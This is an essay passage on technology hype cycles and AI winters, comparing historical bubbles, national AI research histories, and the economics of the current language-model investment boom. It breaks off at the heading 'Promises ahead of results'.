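None of these studies measured how many technologies complete the cycle. In 2024 The Economist followed technologies through decades of Gartner's charts, extending work the investor Michael Mullany did in 2016. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others come into wide use without a boom and bust. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover.

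Together these estimates give a rough idea of how common a bust is. If the fifth of technologies that complete the cycle are the same ones as the four in ten that climb out after entering the trough, then about half of all the technologies fell into it. About 30 percent of the total would then have fallen in and never recovered, and the other 50 percent would have had no trough. This calculation assumes that both estimates refer to the same set of technologies, and it depends on the judgment of Gartner's analysts, who decided where each technology belonged on the curve.

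Gartner does not present the final plateau as certain. A speaker in its presentation *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says that after the trough a technology "might actually reach" the plateau.

### Railways, dot-coms and the theory of Carlota Perez

The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that crashes play a useful role. She divides industrial history into five technological revolutions, which began in 1771 (mechanised cotton mills), 1829 (steam railways), 1875 (steel and electricity), 1908 (the mass-produced car) and 1971 (the microprocessor). Each takes roughly half a century to spread through the economy.

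Perez calls the first half of this process installation. Older industries are running short of profitable projects, so investors look for something new and back many rival firms. Share prices stop tracking profits, and companies build more than their customers can yet use. A crash follows, and governments change the rules. In the second half, which she calls deployment, firms use the leftover capacity, and investors go back to judging firms by their profits. Growth spreads more widely until the technology matures and investors move on again.

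Britain's railway mania of the 1840s fits the pattern well. Buyers of railway shares paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments as the line was built, so a modest sum could secure a large holding. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845. The companies then called in the instalments, many shareholders had to sell, and by 1850 prices had fallen by more than half. Goldfarb and Kirsch consider this bubble several times as large as the dot-com bubble, relative to the British economy. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, but they built about 6,000 miles of railway, which remained usable despite investors' losses.

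The dot-com boom began in earnest on 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, stood at 1,005 that day. It reached 5,132 in March 2000, then fell to 1,185 by September 2002, nearly 77 percent below its peak. Allowing for inflation, it did not regain that peak until January 2018. The share of venture-capital investments made by investors with less than five years in the business rose from 10 percent in the early 1990s to 40 percent by 2000.

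This boom also left behind fibre-optic cable. Telephone companies had laid far more than they needed, which made moving data cheap for years. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, calls the bubble terrible but says it also left behind art-school dropouts and others from outside computing who had learned to program. He recalls that after the crash, rents in the San Francisco area were low, offices and servers were cheap, and for a while people made things because they were useful or delightful, without investors pressing them to grow above all else.

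Some technology investors use such cases to defend booms in general. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) describes how they distinguish "good" industrial bubbles from "bad" speculative ones. The railway mania was both, because speculators' money paid for the track.

The main objection to Perez's theory is that it has only five cases, all of which she knew when she devised it. Its dates are also flexible. She places the fourth revolution's crash in 1929, although that crash had many causes outside the car industry, where the revolution began. The fifth revolution should have settled into a period of broad growth after the crash of 2000, but a larger financial crisis followed in 2008. Perez has since treated the two crashes as parts of one long turning point. This may be right, but a theory that allows a turning point to last eight years is hard to disprove.

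London's electric lighting also fits the theory poorly. The crash there delayed its adoption, while cities without a bubble went ahead with installation.

Perez's theory fits the timing of AI's booms and winters poorly. She argued in 2024 that AI belongs to the information revolution of 1971 and has not started a revolution of its own. But AI's second winter began thirteen years before that revolution's first great crash, and AI stayed out of fashion through the dot-com boom. Her theory does not explain why funders and customers turned away in 1987, but it may help explain the recovery, since neural networks later learned from text and pictures that people put on the web.

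### Four fields with different outcomes

Counts of technologies say little about what fell in each case. Four fields that raised high hopes show how much this varies.

| Technology | What fell | What carried on | Whether it came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational databases | One leading company's shares in 1990 | Sales and research | It never went away |
| Nuclear fusion | American public funding, from the mid-1980s | Experiments, which kept improving | Yes, with a large share of private money |
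| Virtual reality | Consumer products and investment, in the mid-1990s | Military and university work | Yes, from 2012, followed by new disappointments |
| Gene therapy | Trials and industry investment, after 1999 | Laboratory research | Yes, with approved treatments from 2012; share prices later fell again |

Relational databases are the best comparison because they resembled expert systems at the start. Edgar Codd of IBM proposed in 1970 that users should see data as simple tables and let the computer work out how to find things in them. Many people doubted this could be fast enough. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built prototypes. Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that researchers in both databases and expert systems won Turing Awards, but only databases produced a company like Oracle, which became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Oracle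 came close to bankruptcy in 1990 after booking sales too early, but its customers kept using databases.

Haigh blames the failure of expert systems on a lack of skills, but the difficulty of filling them with rules may also have contributed. A company buying a database already had the orders and payroll records to put in it, whereas a company buying an expert system had to get the rules from what its employees knew.

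Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, shows how large the job of writing down knowledge can become. Lenat wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and estimated this would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has 30 million rules but has not become the program he hoped for.

Even within the same industry and decade, some technologies that generate early excitement avoid a bust. It matters whether ordinary customers can use the product on their own after they buy it.

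Government funding for nuclear fusion fell while results improved. American funding had grown after the 1973 oil crisis, and a 1980 law set a goal of a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but Congress never provided the money for it. Oil prices dropped in the 1980s, and in 1986 the government mothballed a newly completed $372 million fusion machine at the Livermore laboratory in California before it had run any experiments. Ten years later Congress cut the annual fusion budget by about a third.

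In 1997, soon after that cut, the European JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, about two-thirds of the power used to heat its fuel. By 2024 private fusion companies had raised more than $7 billion, according to their trade association, although none had yet sold electricity. The price of oil, an external cause in the terms used for AI's winters, explains the American slump at least as well as disappointment with the science does.

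Virtual reality looks more like AI. Head-mounted displays attracted great excitement around 1990, but they were expensive, blurry and often made people feel sick. Nintendo launched its Virtual Boy in 1995 and dropped it within a year. The military and universities went on using the technology for training and research. Smartphones then made small screens and motion sensors cheap, and in 2012 the start-up Oculus used these parts in a headset that revived public interest. Facebook bought the company in 2014 for about $2 billion. Like neural networks, virtual reality recovered only after another industry had made the components it needed. But a mass market has been slow to follow, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost $17.7 billion in 2024 on the division that makes its headsets.

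Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. The first approved trial began in 1990, and within five years a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health warned that researchers and their sponsors had oversold the results. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after a violent immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. Regulators halted the university's trials. A French trial cured children of a severe immune disorder, but some of them developed leukaemia because the new gene had landed next to one that can cause cancer.

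Many companies and investors withdrew, while laboratories worked on safer viruses. European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012, and American regulators approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. Companies then ran into money troubles again, though without a comparable failure of the science. The American company bluebird bio was worth several billion dollars in 2018 and won approval for its treatments, but so few patients received them that it sold itself in 2025 for well under $100 million.

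Gene therapy is better evidence than fusion for the claim that the same steps recur. People expected more from the method than it could deliver, it failed in a way that researchers could explain, and investors left. Anyone using the same viruses would probably have met the same dangers. The second slump had more to do with the cost of selling treatments for rare diseases.

### Why the survivors mislead

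Three of these four fields fell and came back, but examples like these can make recovery look more common than it is, because people choose technologies they have heard of, and those are the ones that survived. Few histories of innovation have a chapter on airships, which lost public confidence after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. If neural networks had stalled in 2012, such histories might now describe AI as an idea that failed in the 1980s.

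The large samples have this problem too. Goldfarb and Kirsch, like Sorescu and her colleagues, began with innovations that later generations judged important, so inventions that crashed and disappeared are mostly missing, which makes recovery look too common. Gartner's analysts put technologies on their charts before anyone knew how they would turn out, so those charts are a better source of failures. But the analysts picked technologies that people were already talking about, so quiet successes are probably missing, which probably makes hype look too common.

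A curve drawn afterwards can also fit by chance. Suppose interest in a technology rose and fell at random, and someone measured it on four dates fixed in advance. The four readings can come in 24 orders. In three of these, the second reading is the highest and the fourth is above the third, which gives a rise, a peak, a trough and a partial recovery. One such technology in eight would therefore appear to follow the hype cycle.

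If a writer can choose which four of ten readings to call the start, peak, trough and plateau, a random series will contain the pattern more than two-thirds of the time. Real interest in a technology is not random, but a writer has the same freedom in choosing the four points. The writer can also choose between news stories, patents, share prices and research grants, and can let the trough last two years or twenty. A fair test would require Gartner, or anyone else, to say beforehand which measure will fall and by when.

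### One bust or several

The counts suggest that an important or much-discussed new technology has roughly an even chance of a bust. The chance is higher for share prices, if Sorescu and her colleagues are right, and probably lower for research funding, though nobody seems to have counted funding busts across many technologies. On this evidence, AI's bust of the late 1980s was ordinary, but its recovery was less so, since more than half of the technologies that reach the trough apparently stay there.

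Repeated busts do happen, but they are harder to assess because the hype cycle includes only one. British railway shares had a smaller boom and fall in the 1830s before the great mania, and many American railways failed in the 1870s and again in the 1890s. Virtual reality and gene therapy have each had two rounds of disappointment, although the second round in gene therapy mainly affected companies.

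*The Economist*'s estimates allow a rough guess at how unusual this is. If a fifth of technologies fall into a trough and recover, and half of those fall again, about one technology in ten would have two busts. Only about one in fifty would have three, because four in ten of those that fell twice would recover and half of those would fall again. Both figures rest on a guess that a recovered technology is as likely to fall as a new one. A technology that already has customers may be less likely to fall.

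By this reckoning AI is unremarkable if Haigh is right that it has had one winter, and fairly unusual if it has had two. But the comparison is unfair, because AI is a goal that people have pursued with several different technologies. If four methods each have an even, independent chance of a bust at some point, the chance that at least two go bust is 11 in 16, or about 69 percent. A field that keeps its name while changing its methods will therefore tend to have repeated busts, even if each method has only one, though some of these busts may not become winters for the whole field.

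## Whether another civilisation would go through the same sequence

Any society that tried several methods of building AI would probably see some of them fail. It is harder to say whether those failures would lead to winters, or would happen when ours did, because nobody can observe a second civilisation. The closest available evidence comes from countries that built up AI research under different governments, and from methods that several people invented independently. The usual history of AI leaves out most of this evidence. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that AI insiders and developers wrote most of the field's histories, usually from a narrowly American perspective.

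### South Korea

South Korea is the best-documented exception to the second winter. Shin's *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (2018) describes the late 1980s and early 1990s as a prosperous time for Korean researchers on the brain, the computer and AI. Shin counted books and articles published in the country between 1981 and 2000 with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence". The number of articles generally rose, while the number of books rose overall with some sharp downturns.

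The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because "brain" and "neuro" also match work in medicine and neuroscience. The graph does not show AI separately or adjust for the overall growth of Korean publishing. The case for a Korean boom depends more on what researchers were doing.

In the early 1980s South Korea had only just begun to make computers, and a newspaper argued in 1984 that the country was not ready to consider anything as advanced as Japan's Fifth Generation project. This changed when a group of researchers came home from the United States, most of them in 1985. Kim Jin-Hyung, who had earned a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then worked for an American company, became chairman of a new Artificial Intelligence Research Association. Its vice-chairman and two of its secretaries had also returned in 1985.

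The association warned against hype from the start. In its May 1986 newsletter, Kim complained that most news reports exaggerated a few successes. He said he had seen many failures caused by expecting too much without enough investment, or by attacking complicated problems with immature technology. The association also organised lectures and workshops to spread this warning. According to *Learning from AI Winter* (Shin, 2018), the group had watched American enthusiasm turn into disillusionment in the late 1970s. If Shin is right, some people in the United States were disappointed in those years even though the wider field was growing.

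Korean researchers also faced difficulties with their own writing system. Hangul, the Korean alphabet, combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks, many of which look alike, so handwriting is hard for a computer to read. Keyboards were awkward too, because people had disagreed about how to mechanise Hangul since the days of typewriters and still hadn't settled the matter, and because most computers required some English.

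This problem appealed to opposing political sides at the time. Chun Doo-Hwan, who had seized power in 1980, promoted advanced technology partly to legitimise his government, and planned a "Teletopia" in which everyone could use computers. The movement against him, which peaked in June 1987, wanted science to serve ordinary people. Kim argued that a computer only experts could use would obstruct democratic access to information. Government and industry both paid for the research, though Shin does not give the amounts.

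The researchers soon met familiar difficulties. By 1992 two of them were writing that existing approaches to AI might be very wrong, and many had turned to neural networks. Lee Yil-Byung designed a network called Sejong Net, which imitated how an animal's optic nerve responds to both the timing and the position of a signal. Some of these attempts achieved little, and Lee blamed computers that could not run a neural network in parallel. Interest still kept growing, and in 1994 Korean researchers hosted an international conference on neural computing, with 300 papers from twenty countries.

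AI methods fell short in South Korea as they had in America, but funders there did not withdraw during the American winter. One reason may be that the Korean field was small and its researchers had promised little. Zhang (2016), in *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, writes that AI there has had its own ups and downs, so the country may have avoided the winter of 1987 without being immune to others.

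### Japan, the Soviet Union and China

Japanese AI also grew through much of the American winter. Nishida (2012), in *The Best of AI in Japan*, reports that membership of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence rose from its founding in 1986 until 1993. He suggests that the founders' enthusiasm attracted members, that government and large companies took a long view, or that researchers already regarded AI as a firm discipline, but admits that "the truth is not known". But a new society tends to grow at first whatever happens to its subject. Membership also stopped rising at about the time the ten-year Fifth Generation project ended, so Japan may have had a later, milder downturn that followed its own government's timetable.

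Japan does not seem to have had an AI winter in the 1970s either. Major AI groups became more common, and work at Kyushu University on converting phonetic spelling into ordinary written Japanese led to a Toshiba word processor in 1979. As in Korea, the script created a use for AI that did not exist in the United States. *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (Unger, 1987) connects Japan's later investment in AI with its writing system.

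The Soviet Union is the closest example of an independent repeat, at least early on. Its philosophical journals condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, and scientists rehabilitated it after Stalin's death. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* describes the subject as flourishing there by 1964, when Western universities had lost interest. In a declassified report, the CIA judged that Soviet progress in search, pattern recognition and machine learning "compares favorably with US advances".

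Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, uses the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences to trace the history of Soviet AI. The Academy set up its first AI council in 1973, the year Britain published Lighthill's report. In 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, with 220 foreign scientists. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general, then campaigned for more support. In 1986 he estimated that 250 people worked in Soviet AI, when the United States probably had several thousand. The Academy made AI a high priority in 1987, just as the American market for expert systems was failing. A national association followed in 1989, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

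Official support for Soviet AI therefore rose in both periods that Americans call winters. Kirtchik gives no yearly funding figures, so funding may not have followed the same pattern. She also shows that committees partly decided what counted as AI. The official AI bodies regarded Kaissa, a world-champion chess program, as operations research because it did not imitate human thought. They also did not include Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their theory of how machines learn from data.

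The leaders of Soviet AI also made different promises. They mostly denied that machines could think, and offered tools for running ports, cities and the planned economy. The planned national computer system for managing the economy was never built in the form its designers wanted. Dmitry Pospelov thought that things like ports and cities were too complicated to describe with strict rules. He tried to give machines rough everyday notions such as "quite far" and "very close", and ran into the same problem of common sense that troubled American researchers. A society with a different ideology and a different purpose for AI therefore still met one of the same technical obstacles. This is better evidence for an internal cause than anything in the American record alone.

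China missed the first boom. In a student study of Chinese AI, Lyu finds no real development until 1979 and attributes the delay to three causes outside AI research: Soviet philosophical objections, the split between China and the Soviet Union, and the Cultural Revolution. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong Library, foreign work on cybernetics and AI then became available very quickly. State programmes supported AI through the 1980s and 1990s, so China's early growth overlapped with the American winter. But the field was starting from almost nothing, under a government determined to catch up, so it had little existing research or funding to lose.

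### How much the countries count

AI research in these four countries and the United States was connected, so they are not five independent cases. The Koreans had studied in America. Soviet scientists toured MIT, Stanford and IBM in 1977, and that year Germogen Pospelov organised a meeting near Leningrad with Donald Michie of Edinburgh. The United States was also influenced by others. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes the American Strategic Computing Initiative as following Japan's project.

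A list of countries that had AI booms clearly contains fewer independent cases than it has entries, because the booms are correlated. If each pair of n cases has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. Five countries with a correlation of 0.6 would count as about one and a half independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation between national AI booms, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

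The countries shared ideas and machines, which should have made their booms and winters coincide, so differences between them are more informative than similarities. A winter in all of them in 1987 would have shown little. They did not all have one, which suggests that local funders and local uses for AI mattered a good deal.

Korea, however, may have differed from America partly because its researchers had seen what happened when others promised too much. A civilisation alone in its universe could learn this way only if it too had several countries and one of them had a bust before the others.

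### Inventions made more than once

Inventions provide many more independent cases than countries do. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody is likely to combine them.

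The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought multiple discovery was the normal case, and that many discoveries appear to have one discoverer only because rivals gave up when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, 17 involved four and the rest involved more.

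Lists like these leave out whatever everybody missed. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree and scientists to blindfolded pickers. If the pickers reach out at random, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

where μ is the average number of people per apple. By this formula the number of triple discoveries divided by the number of double ones is μ/3. Merton's counts give 51/179, so μ is about 0.85. The share that nobody reaches is then e^(−0.85), or roughly 43 percent.

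Chance could therefore produce hundreds of multiple discoveries even while researchers missed two-fifths of the discoveries they could have made. The formula doesn't fit perfectly. It predicts about 11 fourfold discoveries where Merton found 17, probably because some discoveries are easier than others. Researchers can also find later what they missed at first. Multiple discovery is good evidence that a method will be found eventually, but it is a poor guide to when that will happen.

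Objections to AI recur in the same way. Kirtchik recounts a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other according to fixed instructions. Without knowing it, they translate a Portuguese phrase into Russian, and the organiser concludes that computers cannot think. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, now called the Chinese room. Criticism recurred in the United States partly because the same critics wrote again, but that cannot explain the similarity between Dneprov's story and Searle's argument.

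### The loss and return of neural networks

Neural networks offer a chance to compare the invention of a method with its later fortunes. A unit in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Some very simple tasks defeat a unit like this. Suppose that it has two inputs, each on or off, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, four conditions must hold:

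- both inputs off: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is at most zero, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind for much larger problems. They also suspected that adding layers would not help, but offered this only as an intuition for others to confirm or reject.

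Rosenblatt had already tried to train two layers. He usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*. In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt also described rules of thumb for passing errors back to the first layer, but training became unstable unless that layer learned much more slowly.

His difficulty came from the jump between 0 and 1. If w is a weight leading into a hidden unit h, and E is the error at the output, calculus gives

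dE/dw = (dE/dh) × (dh/dw)

If a unit's output can only jump from one value to another, a small change in the weight w usually leaves it unchanged. The last term is then zero and doesn't show which way to move the weight. If the output follows a smooth curve instead, the term has a useful value. Back-propagation repeats this calculation from the network's output back through every layer.

Several people found the basic idea of backpropagation separately. In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) traces it to papers from the early 1960s, including work by Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson in the United States and Lev Pontryagin's group in the Soviet Union. They were control theorists, who study problems such as how to steer a vehicle using the least fuel. In 1967, Shun'ichi Amari of Japan proposed a related way to train networks with several layers, in a paper published in English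 in an American engineering journal. Naskrecki, in *Historical Context and Timeline*, describes this work as published in Japanese and largely unknown in the West, but language cannot be the whole reason it was overlooked there.

Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the general calculation in 1970 in an unpublished master's thesis, written in Finnish. By Liu's account, Paul Werbos developed back-propagation in 1971 but did not publish it until about 1982, the year David Rumelhart reinvented it. In a response to a critic, reprinted by Synced (2020), Geoffrey Hinton agrees that people in other fields invented it long before Rumelhart. He claims only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular.

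Liu thinks control theory leads "almost inexorably" to back-propagation, but his preferred explanation for why the first neural-network researchers missed it is bad luck. He also suggests that they believed real neurons were either on or off, and feared that a network adjusting its weights step by step would get stuck at a poor solution. Rumelhart's well-known 1986 paper came about 25 years after the work in control theory. A technique can be nearly inevitable even if its use in a particular field depends on whose work the researchers there happen to read.

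Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) puts more weight on power. He interviewed participants and describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Olazaran thinks technical superiority cannot explain symbolic AI's victory, because the two sides disagreed about which approach was superior. In a later article, he argued that the official story, that neural networks had failed and had to be abandoned, helped to justify the position symbolic AI had gained. Funding also favoured symbolic AI. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes an official at the Office of Naval Research, one of Rosenblatt's sponsors, on how much more ARPA spent on symbolic AI.

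Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, starts from the principle that people can always interpret scientific evidence in more than one way, so he would have found a social explanation whatever had happened. The field also had a plain technical reason to give up on neural networks in 1969, since it had no reliable way to train several layers. Olazaran acknowledges this when he calls the problem a "reverse salient", the lagging part of a technology that holds back the rest.

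Thomas Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM suggests that the defeat of neural networks was less complete than either side's history implies. Computer science departments dropped them, but engineers who worked on pattern recognition carried on, and the revival began largely outside the leading AI laboratories. Rumelhart, for example, was in a psychology department. With friendlier funders, researchers might have had back-propagation in the 1970s, but they would still have had to wait for faster computers. The early disappointment with neural networks seems hard to avoid, but how long they stayed out of favour seems much more accidental.

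### Determinism and contingency

Philosophers and historians have debated technological determinism, the view that technology develops in a more or less fixed order and shapes society as it does so. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a limited version in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He pointed to simultaneous inventions, the lack of great leaps beyond existing knowledge, and how often people can foresee the next step. He argued that nobody could build a hydroelectric plant before mastering steam power. But he accepted that a society influences how fast technology develops and in which direction, and he thought determinism described capitalism better than other periods.

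In *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe (2015) argues that military and economic competition pushes societies towards similar technologies, whether or not anyone wants the result, because states and companies that refuse a useful technology lose ground to rivals that adopt it. This explanation works best over long periods and among close competitors. It gives a reason to expect that rival states in another civilisation would also end up building AI if it proved useful, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular funder would lose patience in a particular decade.

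The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould is the best-known advocate of contingency. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he argued that replaying the history of life from an early point would lead to a quite different outcome. The philosopher John Beatty showed in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould meant two things by contingency. One is unpredictability, where the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The other is causal dependence, where an outcome would have been different if some earlier event had been.

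Rosenblatt's early death in 1971 is an example of unpredictability, since neural networks' leading advocate might have lived longer on an identical Earth. The Mansfield Amendment is an example of causal dependence because it grew out of the Vietnam War. Causal dependence matters more for another civilisation because its history would differ from ours from the beginning.

Separating the order of events from their timing resolves much of the disagreement. Any civilisation would need machines able to run large neural networks before it could develop those networks. No similar constraint required American officials to cut AI funding in one decade and American companies to abandon AI in the next.

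### Changing one condition at a time

A more practical test is to imagine one feature of our history changed and ask which steps in the usual sequence would remain. The table's entries are judgements based on the evidence on countries and inventions and on the models of funding.

| Condition changed | Promises outrun results | A method falls short | Money leaves the whole field | Effect on timing |
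|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent funders | Likely | Likely | Less likely | Funders leave at different times |
| No Cold War | Likely, for other purposes | Likely | Possible | Probably a later start |
| Slowly improving hardware | Likely | Likely, for longer | More likely, perhaps repeatedly | Much longer waits |
| Patient funders | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Gradual changes with no clear date |

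Having many funders helps protect a field from a winter only if they make up their own minds. Suppose a single funder has a 30 percent chance of leaving after a disappointment. If four equal funders each have that chance and decide independently, the chance that at least three leave is only about 8 percent. If they copy each other, it rises towards 30 percent. The expert-systems market had many customers and investors, but it still collapsed because so many of them lost interest at the same time.

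Without the Cold War, AI would have lacked many of its first sponsors. American agencies wanted machines to translate Russian, the military paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, and the missile and space races made control theory important to both sides. There would also have been no Mansfield Amendment. But governments have other reasons to pay for AI. Japan wanted to lead in computing, and Chun wanted legitimacy. Another civilisation would probably find a similar reason to fund AI and promise too much from it, perhaps after a slower start.

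Hardware has the largest effect on how long a slump might last. Moravec estimated that programs before 1990 fell short of the computing power they needed by a factor of a hundred million, which is between 26 and 27 doublings. Closing that gap would take about 27 years at one doubling a year, but more than a century at one every four years, long enough for several generations to raise hopes and disappoint them. But slow progress might also make people more modest, and it would give makers of specialised AI computers longer before ordinary machines overtook their products.

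A civilisation that built fast parallel computers for games or weather forecasting before it thought of AI might start with neural networks and skip the symbolic era. Its researchers could still promise too much about them, but they would avoid most of the long wait for hardware.

Patient funders would do the most to prevent a winter. In the simple model of delayed funding, gentle corrections produce no swings, and Nishida's suggestion about long-term money in Japan is consistent with this. But patient funding doesn't improve the method being funded, and may keep money in a poor one. *Deep Learning’s Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* attributes a serious shortage of specialists, felt especially in Japan, to the lack of machine learning activity in the 1990s.

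Disappointment would still occur under all four changes, because it only takes people being hopeful about a problem harder than it looks. A winter also requires funders who hear about the failure late, react strongly and treat one method's failure as the whole field's. Many civilisations might have such funders, but those in Japan and South Korea seem to have partly avoided this pattern in the late 1980s, while researchers there worked on some of the same methods.

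Another civilisation would probably be much more likely to have at least one bust than to repeat our schedule of winters. If each of four methods has an independent 50 percent chance of a bust, as in the rough calculation for technologies in general, the chance of at least one bust is about 94 percent. For the schedule, suppose that a civilisation has exactly two winters, which begin at random moments in its first seventy years of AI research. Our winters are usually said to have begun 18 and 31 years after the Dartmouth workshop. The chance that one of the other civilisation's winters begins within three years of the first date, and the other within three years of the second, is 2 × (6/70)², or about 1.5 percent.

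Four such methods would produce exactly two busts only 6 times in 16, which lowers the chance to about half a percent even if every bust became a winter. These assumptions are crude, and the dates would cluster more if hardware improved at the same pace everywhere. But the gap between 94 percent and half a percent is so wide that someone could be nearly certain another civilisation would suffer disappointments in AI and still have almost no reason to expect our two winters.

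## Whether the present boom shares the conditions of earlier ones

The latest phase of the present boom is based on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and used in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Nobody yet knows how this boom will end, so it cannot count as evidence for or against a recurring sequence. But we can check whether the conditions that preceded earlier busts are present again, and the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 shows how some of those conditions work today.

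### Expert systems and language models

In his paper for the AAAI's 2026 conference, Senator compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s. He asks what happened to earlier AI techniques once people understood their limits, and leaves aside whether language models can reason. He wrote the paper in 2025, before the fall in share prices.

He regards both technologies as ways of capturing human knowledge. Engineers wrote the rules of an expert system by hand, whereas a language model gets its knowledge from the internet. The model therefore has far more knowledge, but nobody has checked all of it, and it is hard to inspect because it is spread over a huge number of weights.

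Both technologies also came to dominate research. Nine papers at the 1982 AAAI conference had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. Language models appeared in the titles of two papers in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Senator does not adjust for the conference's growth, but the conference cannot have grown fast enough to explain the rise.

Today's AI may share a weakness of expert systems, which often solved only a small part of a professional's job and so saved little time even when they worked. A program that diagnosed illnesses did not help doctors much, because doctors spend most of their day on other things. Senator cites a Stanford report in which 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one function, and an MIT project that found 95 percent of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. Both findings could be right, since it is easier to use a tool somewhere in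 a company than to make a project profitable.

The present boom differs from earlier ones mainly in scale. Senator estimates that investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, and that corporate investment in AI was more than $252 billion in 2024. Prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the 2024 figure is more than eighty times as large after inflation, although the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of investment. Many researchers have also moved from universities to companies, because large models need expensive infrastructure. A commercial bust might therefore affect research faster than it did in the 1980s.

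Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or what he calls explosion. Disillusionment means the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, investment disappears and researchers stop using the word "AI". Realism means the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes one component among many. Explosion means the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He thinks, and hopes, that realism is most likely. He also describes a darker path in which competing companies release systems carelessly, a disaster follows, and governments respond with rules so broad that funding disappears, though no earlier winter began that way.

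His categories overlap more than he suggests. He gives the internet as an example of explosion, yet internet shares crashed first. Expert systems are his example of disillusionment, but he also describes how companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their databases, which sounds like realism. The technique stayed in use even though the boom ended in disillusionment for the companies that sold expert systems, and the same could happen with language models.

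### Few funders

A few companies pay for most of today's data centres, much as a few government offices paid for most early AI research. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Their total for 2025 was $410 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited by the technology site Tom's Hardware.

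Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion, for a total of about $730 billion. If Amazon alone halved its plan, the total would fall by 15 percent to about $620 billion, still well above the 2025 level. The total would have to fall by 44 percent to return to that level, so several of the companies would have to cut their plans at the same time.

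The companies funding the boom might all cut spending together, because they increasingly depend on the same lenders. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that four large technology companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses generated, and every company except Microsoft had to use reserves or raise money. Although there are many lenders and shareholders, they read the same news and can all lose confidence at once.

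AI companies also depend on each other. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Nvidia backs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) quotes a warning from the European Central Bank about "mutual commitments and interlinked ownerships" in the industry. If one company cannot pay, its suppliers lose revenue that they may need to repay their own debts.

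None of these figures covers university research grants, which mattered most in the earlier booms and winters. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that the winter of the 1980s was partly caused by American cuts to research in the 1970s. Hendler argued that the effect took five to ten years to appear because projects already approved ran their course. His premise is doubtful, as ARPA's funding for its main centres hardly fell in the 1970s. But the delay he describes is a reason not to judge the health of research from a few months of data.

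### Promises ahead of results

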